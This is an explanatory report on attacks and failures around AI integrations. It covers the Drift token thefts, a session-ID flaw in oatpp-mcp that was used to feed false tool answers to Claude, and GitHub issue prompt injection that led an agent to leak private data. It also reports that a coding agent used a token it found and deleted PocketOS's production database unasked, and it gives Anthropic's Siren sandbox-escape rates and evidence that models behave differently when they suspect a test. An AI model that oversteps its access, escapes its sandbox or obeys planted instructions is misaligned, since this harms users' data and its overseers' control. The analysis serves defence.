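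The usual figure for the size of the campaign comes from Austin Larsen of the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), who told CyberScoop, "GTIG is aware of over 700 potentially impacted organizations." Later accounts often omit "potentially". Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), for instance, says business applications were compromised at "700+ entities". Salesforce mentioned only a "small number of customers". By late September, nearly 40 companies had publicly said that the campaign involved them, including more than 20 cybersecurity vendors. At least one of these companies, the identity company Okta, had lost nothing. Hundreds of victims is plausible, and Cloudflare also uses the word "hundreds", but nobody has published a confirmed count.

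### Claims, arrests and lawsuits

It is still unclear who was behind the thefts. ShinyHunters and two allied groups claimed responsibility, but Larsen told The Hacker News in August 2025 that Google had no compelling evidence connecting UNC6395 to other groups. The FBI also listed UNC6395 separately from UNC6040, which broke into Salesforce accounts by a different route, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns of UNC6040 and UNC6395* (2025).

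The claim gained some support in October. Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reported that Salesforce had told customers it had credible intelligence that ShinyHunters planned to release data from the Drift incident. But having the data would not prove that the group had stolen it.

Police arrested several alleged members of ShinyHunters in autumn 2026. KSL's *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* covers one arrest in the Netherlands, and *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement* (Greig, 2026) reports another that followed a breach at the FBI. *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the FBI arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive in October. None of these arrests has a known connection to the Drift thefts.

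The lawsuit most directly about Drift is a proposed class action in Georgia against Salesloft and AppFolio, a property software company. It concerns the personal information of more than 72,000 people, according to *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025). A larger group of suits targets Salesforce, and a federal judge in California combined 13 of them in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). Salesforce moved to dismiss the combined case in May.

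The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation reviewed 41 suits over stolen Salesforce data and found that each breach had involved tricking a Salesforce customer directly (*Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer*, 2025), so the suits should not all be counted as Drift cases.

Attackers have since stolen from other suppliers in much the same way. From October 2025 they stole tokens from Gainsight, whose software also connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta says the theft exposed more than 200 organisations. In June 2026 attackers did the same to Klue, a market intelligence company. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, names the security vendors Huntress and Tanium among the customers whose data was exposed.

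### Telling the thief from the application

The token could not be used to tell the thief from Drift, but Salesforce's logs held other evidence, the best of which was the network address. Drift's own traffic should come only from a known set of addresses, and after the thefts Salesloft told its partners to treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. Google's list of the intruder's addresses has 20 entries, and 18 of them are exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and that a sales chatbot has no obvious reason to use.

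The other two addresses belonged to the hosting companies DigitalOcean and AWS. Drift ran on AWS, so a monitoring rule that treated any AWS address as normal for Drift would have missed several days of reconnaissance at Cloudflare, all of it from the one AWS address. A rule that allowed only Drift's exact addresses would have caught it, but would fail if the intruder sent requests through Drift's own servers.

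A request also normally includes a *user agent*, text that names the client software. Google flagged "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" as malicious, and an administrator who saw it in the logs would have had good reason to investigate. But other names on Google's list are the defaults of common Python libraries, which many harmless scripts use. The caller chooses the text, so a more careful thief could have copied the name Drift normally sends. User agents are therefore useful for searching old logs but poor protection against future attacks.

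Monitoring query volume tends to reveal the theft too late. A counting query returns a single number, so it adds little volume, and Cloudflare thinks the intruder looked up the company's API limits to stay within them and avoid detection. The export was large, but anyone alerted when it began would have had less than three and a half minutes to understand the alert and cut off Drift's access before it finished. Drift may also have had legitimate reasons to move a lot of data, so a low alarm threshold could cause too many false alarms.

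Combining the clues works better. Darktrace's software detected a login from a rare address, followed by queries, a bulk job and a deletion. At one company, everything after the login took less than a minute. The software recommended disabling the account, but the company had set it to wait for a person's approval. Foulger works for Darktrace, which sells this kind of monitoring, but the example fairly illustrates its limits. Detection could have prevented this theft only if the software had been allowed to disable the account without approval, and then a false alarm would also have cut off the real chatbot.

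### What stopped the thief at Okta

CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares two security companies that the same intruder targeted. Zscaler lost customers' names, contact details and licensing information, and the text of some support cases. Okta lost nothing because it had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved IP addresses. When the intruder tried to use a stolen Okta token from an unapproved address, Salesforce refused it.

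This is unusually good evidence that a security control works, though the intruder did not try very hard. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described a "short burst of attempts", probably from one automated script. A thief with hundreds of other tokens had little reason to keep trying one that failed. The same kind of restriction protected Okta again when attackers breached Gainsight.

Other Drift customers could have done the same, since Drift had declared its addresses in advance and Salesforce lets customers restrict API access by address. But doing so takes work. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes first putting all the company's employees on a corporate network with fixed exit addresses. Many other online services do not offer address restrictions. Bradbury wants them to take a few clicks to set up, instead of days or weeks of testing.

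Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less, because the thief also had refresh tokens, and an intruder who is still inside the supplier's systems can steal the next token. Even a one-hour access token would have allowed the one-minute theft that Darktrace recorded. Cloudflare now replaces its integration secrets every week, but the intruder spent only about four and a half days in its Salesforce account, so a weekly change could easily have come too late.

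Zscaler's case is a better argument for revoking tokens promptly. The company had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. Revoking it in July would have prevented the theft. Since Zscaler no longer used Drift, any sustained activity under that token in August should also have triggered an immediate alarm. Salesforce's warning arrived a week after the thefts had ended.

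Bradbury argues that sender-constrained tokens could have prevented the central problem. He favours Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that ties each token to a private key held by the client. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but he is right that it would stop a thief who had copied only the tokens from using them.

The Drift intruder took more than tokens, however, and might well have stolen the private key too if Salesloft had stored it in an environment variable or beside the tokens on AWS. The intruder could then have produced valid proofs from anywhere. Keeping the key in hardware that signs requests without revealing it would prevent that, but an intruder who controlled Drift's server could still have the hardware sign malicious requests. Salesforce would then receive a valid token and a valid proof. If the request came from one of Drift's approved addresses,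 Okta's restriction would not stop it either.

The thief would still be worse off than in August 2025, because every theft would have to go through Drift's servers, where Salesloft could notice it, and access would end once Salesloft regained control of the machine. Until then, the only protection would be limits on what Drift itself may do. At Cloudflare, Drift's credential let its holder list every type of record and export the text of the company's support cases, which seems far more than a chatbot needs to connect website visitors with the company. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each outside application only the access it needs, and never to connect one through an administrator's account.

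## oatpp-mcp: session IDs that a stranger could reuse

oatpp-mcp is a small open-source program for building MCP servers. An attacker could request session IDs from a server built with it, disconnect, and wait for the server to give one of those IDs to another client. The server would then treat the attacker's requests as that client's and send the answers to that client's AI model. Unlike the Drift intruder, the attacker would not have to break into a supplier to steal tokens.

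The software security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-6515, on 20 October 2025. Oat++ is a C++ web framework, and oatpp-mcp lets developers offer parts of an Oat++ application to AI agents as tools. The fullest account is JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025).

### How requests and answers find each other

An MCP client is the part of an AI application that communicates with an MCP server. In the version of MCP that oatpp-mcp used over the web, the client keeps a connection open, and the server sends messages over it called *server-sent events* (SSE). When the client opens the connection, the server replies with an address that contains a session ID. To list the server's tools or call one, the client sends a separate web request to that address, and the server returns the result over the open connection.

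The client's requests may arrive over different network connections, so the server uses the session ID to decide which client each request belongs to and where to send the answer. If a stranger sends a request to the address for Maria's session, the server runs it and sends the result only to Maria's assistant. The attack is therefore better suited to feeding false data to someone else's agent than to stealing data.

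### A memory address as an ID

oatpp-mcp kept a record of each open session in memory and used the record's memory address as the session ID. Two open sessions can't have the same address, so the IDs distinguished one client from another. But when a session closes, the program frees the memory, and common memory allocators often reuse the address for a later record.

An attacker could therefore open many sessions, note their IDs and close them. The server might then give one of those IDs to a legitimate client that connected later. The attacker only had to keep sending requests with the noted IDs until one matched a live session.

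JFrog considers this a violation of MCP's requirement that session IDs be unique and cryptographically secure, meaning nobody can predict them. It also notes that the original SSE specification did not explicitly require uniqueness. The requirement came with Streamable HTTP, the transport (way of carrying messages) that replaced SSE, so a developer who followed only the older specification could have missed it.

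Random IDs would have made the attack hopeless. MITRE's *CWE-6*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a formula for how long an attacker should expect to spend guessing before finding a valid session ID:

```
seconds = (2^B + 1) / (2 × A × S)
```

B is the number of bits of *entropy*, or unpredictability, in each ID, A is the number of guesses per second, and S is the number of valid IDs at any moment. Suppose the IDs have 128 random bits, the server has 10,000 live sessions, and the attacker makes a million guesses a second. The top of the fraction is about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, and the bottom is 2 × 10^10, so the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10^28 seconds, or more than 10^20 years.

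With 32 bits of entropy and only 1,000 guesses a second, the same formula gives less than four minutes. A long ID can still have little entropy. Karnes's *Insufficient Session ID Length* gives the example of a 16-character ID whose first half never changes. Only the second half is random, so the ID has 32 bits of entropy instead of 64. Memory addresses are also long, but those within one program tend to follow a pattern.

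The formula doesn't apply to recycled addresses, because the attacker is trying old IDs rather than guessing. Someone with a list of 1,000 old IDs could try them all in under two minutes at ten requests a second, then start again. How long a match takes depends on how soon a new client connects and which free address the server picks. JFrog doesn't report how often this succeeds.

### The wrong package

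JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client connected to a test server that returned the names of Python packages. While the user asked for an image-processing package, the attacker sent the server many requests under previously used session IDs, asking for a different, malicious package. Claude showed the user the attacker's package instead of the answer to the user's own request.

MCP clients have some protection against stray answers because each request carries a number, the server copies it into the answer, and the client accepts only numbers it is expecting. But *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the official TypeScript and Python libraries number requests by counting upwards, so an attacker can send requests with many low numbers until one matches. Once the client has accepted a false answer under that number, it stops waiting for the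 real one, which is probably why Claude dropped the real answer.

JFrog calls this "prompt hijacking". The false answer comes from the correct server over the correct connection, so an agent that is wary of text from web pages would have no particular reason to distrust it. The attacker doesn't tamper with the model or what the user typed.

The demonstration ended with a bad package recommendation, and the attacker would still need the user or a coding agent to install the package to do harm. The attacker is also limited to answers that the server's tools can produce. If the server only reports the weather, the attacker could make it send the forecast for the wrong city, which is a nuisance. A tool that fetches web pages would be much more useful to the attacker, who could choose a page containing planted instructions.

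### How serious the flaw was

JFrog scored the flaw 6.8 out of 10, or medium, based on factors listed in the official record (reproduced by GCVE, 2025). The attack is complex and needs some action by the victim. It doesn't expose confidential data, but it can seriously corrupt or block the answers a client receives. On the day of disclosure, CISA listed exploitation as "none".

The attacker also needs network access to the server, and the server must be using SSE. The flaw does not affect oatpp-mcp servers that instead exchange messages directly with a client on the same machine.

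JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), lists every version as affected and offers no mitigation. In January 2026 Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-42788* still had no information about a fixed version. The project may have been inactive. In October 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed that the code had last changed in December 2024, four days after the project was created. Only 46 GitHub users had starred it, so it was probably not widely used. Far more popular MCP software turned out to have a related fault.

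### When a good ID leaks

The official MCP library for Python generated random session IDs that nobody could realistically guess. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) explains that before version 1.27.2, a server built with the library looked up a session by its ID alone. The server checked that each request had a valid token, but not that the token belonged to whoever had opened the session.

Suppose another customer of the same service finds Maria's session ID in a log. He can log in as himself and send requests in her session. Over SSE, the answers go to Maria's client, as they did with oatpp-mcp. Over Streamable HTTP, he receives them himself. The flaw was rated 7.1, higher than the one in oatpp-mcp, even though the attacker has to obtain the ID from somewhere else.

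A stranger can sometimes get a session ID from logs, because the SSE transport puts the ID in the web address, and servers and proxies routinely log addresses.

The official Ruby library needed two fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-33946* (2026) describes how anyone with a valid session ID could take over the victim's event stream. Version 0.9.2 fixed this in March, but OSV's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026) shows that someone with a stolen ID could still make tool calls in the victim's session until version 0.23.0, in July.

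If a server accepts a session ID as proof of who is calling, the ID becomes a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use, often without the scope and lifetime limits of a proper token. JFrog recommends random session IDs, unpredictable message numbers and sessions that expire. Unpredictable message numbers would help even after a session ID leaked, because the user's client would reject false answers with the wrong numbers. They would not stop a stranger from using the session to delete a record, because the server would run the tool call before the client rejected the answer.

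The Python library now prevents strangers from reusing session IDs by recording who opened each session and checking that every request comes from the same caller. When anyone else presents the ID, the server gives the same "not found" reply as for a session that doesn't exist.

This check can still fail if many people reach the server through one hosted application and share its OAuth client ID. In that case, the server must also compare the user named in each token.

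The rules already covered most of this. The security guidance for the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) forbids servers to use sessions for authentication. It requires session IDs to be unpredictable and servers that implement authorization to verify every request. It also recommends storing session data under a combination of user ID and session ID, with the user ID taken from the verified token. If someone then presented another user's session ID with their own token, the server would find no matching session.

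The same guidance describes a version of the attack on services whose servers share a message queue. The attacker sends a request to one server under the victim's session ID. That server puts the request in the queue, and the server that holds the victim's connection picks it up and delivers it to the victim. Both servers may be working as intended, but neither checks who sent the request.

### The July 2026 revision

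MCP removed sessions in its revision of 28 July 2026. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), Streamable HTTP no longer has a session ID header, and each request carries the protocol details that the server used to store at the start of a session. Without a shared session, a stranger's request can no longer place an answer on Maria's connection as it could in oatpp-mcp.

Security was not the main reason for the change. Alexander, who wrote the proposal, argues that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed. A server that stored a shopping basket in the session might therefore lose it before the next call, or share it between unrelated conversations. Sessions also complicated large deployments. According to the Model Context Protocol blog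 (2026), these had needed a shared session store and a way to keep sending each client to the same server.

Servers that need to keep data between calls now use a *handle*, an ID that the model passes back as part of a tool call. In Alexander's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its ID, and the model includes that ID whenever it adds an item. Handles let several sub-agents share one basket while each keeps its own browser, which a single session would not allow.

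But the ID is now in the conversation. Alexander expects such IDs to turn up in chat logs, prompts for sub-agents and text that people copy and paste. If the server lets anyone with the ID use the basket, a stranger can change Maria's order, and her agent may later read whatever the stranger put there.

The current Model Context Protocol guidance calls this "state handle hijacking", and its rules closely follow the old ones for sessions. Servers must not treat having a handle as authentication, and they should tie each handle to an authenticated user. Alexander compares a handle to the ID of a Google document. The ID appears in web addresses and browser histories, but it doesn't give strangers access because Google checks the reader's account.

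A server with no login has no account to check, so anyone who obtains the handle can use it. For these servers, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of entropy and a limited lifetime. The entropy prevents guessing and the limited lifetime reduces how long a leaked handle works, but someone can still misuse the handle before it expires.

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri agree that the revision eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warn that it leaves developers to protect the state themselves. For instance, if a server uses predictable IDs for paused tasks, an attacker might take over another user's task while it waits for approval. The three work for Akamai, which sells protection for such systems, but Alexander's own proposal supports their point. The protocol treats handles as ordinary text, so it cannot enforce rules about them.

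This makes mistakes harder to fix centrally. The Python library's developers could add one check and protect every server that installed the update and used the library's own login system. For handles, each server's developer has to write the check, because the library has no general way to identify the handle in a tool call or its owner.

Most developers may have little to change. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers in which 90% never referred to a session ID in their own code, and only 2.5% used one to store application data. Large services such as GitHub and Stripe already use IDs that the model passes back. However, the 90% were not necessarily safe before, because their libraries could create and look up sessions for them.

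Older servers also don't change just because the specification does. A client that supports both versions will still use the old one with a server that hasn't been updated, and the SSE transport remains in the specification as a deprecated feature. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its products on the day of the release, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An oatpp-mcp server with the original code will keep issuing memory addresses as session IDs until somebody rewrites that part or turns it off.

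## PocketOS: a coding agent uses a token made for another job

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS when it found a credential that nobody had given it for the job, and it used that credential to delete the data without being asked. No outsider stole a token, entered a session or planted an instruction for the agent to read.

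The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool that can read files and run commands, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose its actions. Most of the evidence comes from two parties with a stake in the dispute. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor and the hosting company Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Crane and Railway agree on the main events but not on how much protection Railway offered.

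### From a staging task to a missing database

The agent was working in PocketOS's *staging* environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane doesn't describe further, and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway *volume*, the storage attached to a service. This required a Railway token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. It sent Railway's API a single deletion request, and Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

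The volume held PocketOS's live data. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working on staging came to pick a production volume. The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, and the latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

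Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement, dated 27 April, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Earlier accounts, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, say PocketOS had lost three months of records. In the end, PocketOS and its customers had about three days of disruption and a lot of emergency work.

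The deletion happened on 24 April, since Crane wrote that it was on a Friday afternoon and that 23 April was the day before. Later accounts disagree about the date. *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds*, for example, gives 25 April, which is probably the date of Crane's post.

*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, mentions a 30-hour outage, which seems to be a misreading. Crane's "30+ hours" was how long he had waited since the deletion for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, his customers were already working from the old backup.

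### Why a token for domains could delete storage

According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which its services appear. But Railway had issued a token with access to everything in the account.

Abdelwahab lists four ways to authenticate to Railway's API, from broadest to narrowest. The last column below follows from his description of what each one can reach.

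| Credential | Where it works | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace the account belongs to | Yes, and the agent found one of these |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Probably, unless PocketOS had limited it to staging or to another project |
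| OAuth | Whatever the user grants to an outside application | Only if the user had granted that permission |

Crane claimed Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", or all-powerful. Railway's list shows he was wrong about environments and resources. He seems to have been right about operations, at least for ordinary tokens. The first three token types on the list differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that can manage domains but not delete storage. OAuth permissions are finer, but Railway designed them for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

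So choosing a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's production services, a careful developer would have picked a project token for the production environment, and that token could probably also have deleted the production volume. It would have protected only the company's other projects and environments. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

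Railway also could not tell that an agent was calling. The agent used a bearer token, and Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured the request as it would have honoured one from a developer's command line or an automated script.

The defences that would have hindered the Drift thief would have done little here. If the token had been sender-constrained, the agent might have found the private key on the user's machine as easily as it found the token. The request would probably also have passed Okta's restriction on network addresses, because it came from a computer that PocketOS normally used.

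### Two ways to delete the same volume

Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that someone deleted through its dashboard, so the person could cancel the deletion. The API erased the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

The difference existed because customers use the API mainly for automation, such as programs that test and release new code, and these programs rely on an operation running as soon as they call it. A developer who writes a deletion into such a script has usually had time to think about it, and perhaps to test it. An agent can decide on a deletion and send the request within seconds, with no person involved.

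After the incident, Railway changed the API so that all deletions wait 48 hours, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. If these delays had already been in place, the PocketOS incident would almost certainly have been minor, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes.

Delayed deletion is useful because it works even when the service doesn't know who sent a request or why. The agent had passed the only identity check, and a delay would help equally against a thief with a stolen token or a buggy script. But someone has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. PocketOS's customers needed their data every day, whereas a company might not miss an old archive for weeks. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't stop an agent from copying the data, or from connecting to the database and overwriting its records.

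Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, is weak because an agent that can send a deletion request can also send a name. Costello got past two of ServiceNow's confirmations without seeing them. Crane's other suggestions, such as a text message to a person, would work better, but unlike a delay, they would also stall legitimate scripts that run at night when nobody is there to answer.

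The two sides also disagree about the backups. Crane points to Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that a copy stored in the same place as the original is hardly a backup. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the old API operation only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

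The recovery supports Railway's claim that the data still existed. But Crane could not see or restore Railway's copies himself, and for more than a day Railway could not tell him whether those copies would help. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy with a different company, under a credential not stored on the same computer, it could have recovered without waiting for Railway.

### Whether PocketOS was to blame

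Some people blame PocketOS. One reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an AI agent delete volumes, and another replied that many developers now set their agents to approve everything automatically. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production code. On this view, Railway's token worked as tokens normally do, and the mistake was leaving it where an agent could find it.

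This is partly right. By Crane's account, the agent had a staging task, and PocketOS did not know what the token could do. He doesn't describe any decision to give the agent production access. But leaving a production token in a file the agent could read gave it that access in practice, which is the danger NIST had warned about.

Crane says that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete volumes. Even if the token had been limited to domains, an agent could have used it to remove the addresses customers used to reach the service. Running the agent in an isolated environment with only the staging credentials would have been safer. Narrowing an agent's authority each time someone gives it work would not have been enough, because nobody gave the agent this token.

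Still, Railway was in a better position to prevent the loss. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the token creation process did not make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Every developer who created a token that way had the same hidden risk. Railway could reduce that risk for all of them with one API change, whereas each customer would have had to find its own forgotten tokens.

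Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server instead. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the server uses short-lived tokens that the user doesn't have to store on disk. These are improvements, but the PocketOS agent bypassed the safer routes by calling the API directly with a token from a file, and an agent connected to the MCP server could do the same if an old token were still on the computer. Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only a fixed set of tools is therefore too strong.

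Crane is just as angry with Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a production environment. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, so it is hard to judge whether a safeguard failed or was never on. He says the project had explicit safety rules, but the rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive git commands, which change the stored history of a project's code. The spirit of the rule clearly covers deleting a database, but a filter that enforced its wording would have let the agent's request through, because a request to a hosting company's API is not a git command.

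### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had acted. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as the agent "on the record".

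It is better to treat the agent's apology as generated text. A language model answers questions about its own behaviour the way it answers any others, by producing words that fit the preceding text. Here, that text probably included a set of rules, the agent's own commands and a question from a user who had just lost his database. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely reply whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* sensibly advised readers to be sceptical of the details that came from the chatbot.

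Some of the agent's statement can be checked against other evidence. A full record of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. Crane says the rules it quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. But a list of commands cannot confirm the claim that the agent "guessed". Reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards, though even that reasoning might be incomplete.

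Railway's explanation has a similar weakness. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence beyond the action itself. The main remedies, a narrower token or a delay, would have limited the damage whatever led the model to send the request.

### How often models use what they find

A single incident can't show how common this behaviour is. Anthropic has tested for it by putting models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026) reported the results in November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39%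 for Claude Mythos 5. These rates count credentials and files together, so they don't show how often a model would use a token made for another job, as happened at PocketOS.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published a fuller description of a test of this kind, called Siren. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain that each model gets a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Yang (2026) adds in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that Anthropic built 26 faulty sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, with files, credentials or simulated internet services as bait. The task might be urgent or involve searching for something, but it never included instructions to leave the sandbox or permission to use what was outside. A second, secure sandbox surrounded the faulty one so that the models could not harm real systems.

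Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without such authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5, as Loupia (2026) also reports in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. These rates are lower than Pogorelec's, perhaps because they exclude cases where the model had some justification for using what it found.

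The drop from Mythos 5 is large, and Anthropic isn't sure what caused it. Its researchers think training on examples and exercises that involve respecting boundaries may have helped.

These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to misuse a credential in ordinary work. Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its products, so the rates could be higher than in normal use. But the models may also behave better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in a separate set of audits, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

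The PocketOS agent also faced a different situation from the models in Siren. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a sandbox, and the agent could open the file containing the token without breaking out of anything. A model that has learned not to break out of a sandbox might not treat a token in a readable file as off limits.

Siren's results on prevention apply more directly. Anthropic added instructions that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report the problem if it lacked permission. According to Yang, these instructions reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox and an automatic check of each command against the user's intent. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

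Crane argues that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is "advisory, not enforcing". He is right that a service's safety should not depend on one, and Anthropic warns that these measures do not replace fixing the sandbox. But an instruction can evidently make a large difference if it fits the situation. An instruction to stop and report any credential problem would have applied directly to the mismatch at PocketOS, while a ban on destructive git commands did not.

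## GitHub: issue text from strangers directs agents with private access

The PocketOS agent went wrong without outside influence, but agents that work on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, often read text from strangers. Anyone with an account can open an *issue*, such as a bug report or a suggestion, in a typical public repository. If an agent follows an instruction planted in an issue (prompt injection), the stranger can use whatever the agent can access.

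In May 2025 security researchers used a GitHub issue to make an agent publish its user's private information, which the agent already had access to. In February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline. The thief had probably got the token through an agent that sorted Cline's issues, although that agent had never held the token and had no permission to publish anything.

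### A leak from a Pac-Man repository

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner ran the demonstration described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). Their test user had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. The user ran Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop application and connected it to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server.

The researchers, posing as a stranger, opened an issue in the public Pac-Man repository. They complained that the game's author deserved more recognition and asked for a section about the author based on the introductory files in all of the author's repositories. The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read this one, opened the private repositories and created a *pull request*, a proposed change to a repository's files, in the public one. The proposed text included the names of private projects,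 the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Anyone could read it as soon as Claude opened the pull request, even if the user never accepted the change.

GitHub's access checks all worked correctly. Users following GitHub's 2025 set-up instructions gave the MCP server a personal access token, which carries the authority of the user's own account. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that this token let the server reach private data. The user was allowed to read the issue, read the private files and open a pull request on the game's repository, so an agent with the user's token could do all three. GitHub checked each call separately and had no rule against copying text from a private repository into a public one, which the owner of both is free to do.

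Claude's desktop application asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user might have noticed that the agent was trying to read private projects to answer a question about Pac-Man. But Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

### Separating private data from public text

In his post *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that the agent had access to private data, read malicious instructions and had a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak.

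The simplest fix is a token that works only for the Pac-Man repository. The planted issue could still have led Claude to propose a silly or harmful change to the game, but Claude could not have copied any private files. GitHub limits *GitHub Apps*, a type of integration, in a similar way. An app acting for a user can access only what both the user and the app have permission to access, and only in accounts where it is installed.

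Invariant considers fixed token permissions too rigid for many agents, since a developer may want help with a different repository every hour. It proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Under this rule, Claude could not have opened another repository after reading the Pac-Man issues until the user started a new session. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but this one is simple enough for others to build. It would block some legitimate work, such as updating a private project to match a change in a public library. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also still carry text from one repository to the next. Using separate agents with separate tokens for public and private work would not prevent this either if the agents shared notes.

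GitHub (2025) introduced an optional "lockdown mode" for its MCP server in December 2025 that deals with the malicious instructions instead. When a user turns it on, the server returns an error if the agent tries to read a public issue by someone without permission to change the repository's code. Claude would never have received the planted text, but it also could not have read genuine bug reports from strangers, so the mode is of little use to maintainers who want an agent to handle those reports. The same release began filtering out invisible characters and hidden text by default, but this would not have removed the request Willison quotes, which was in plain, visible English.

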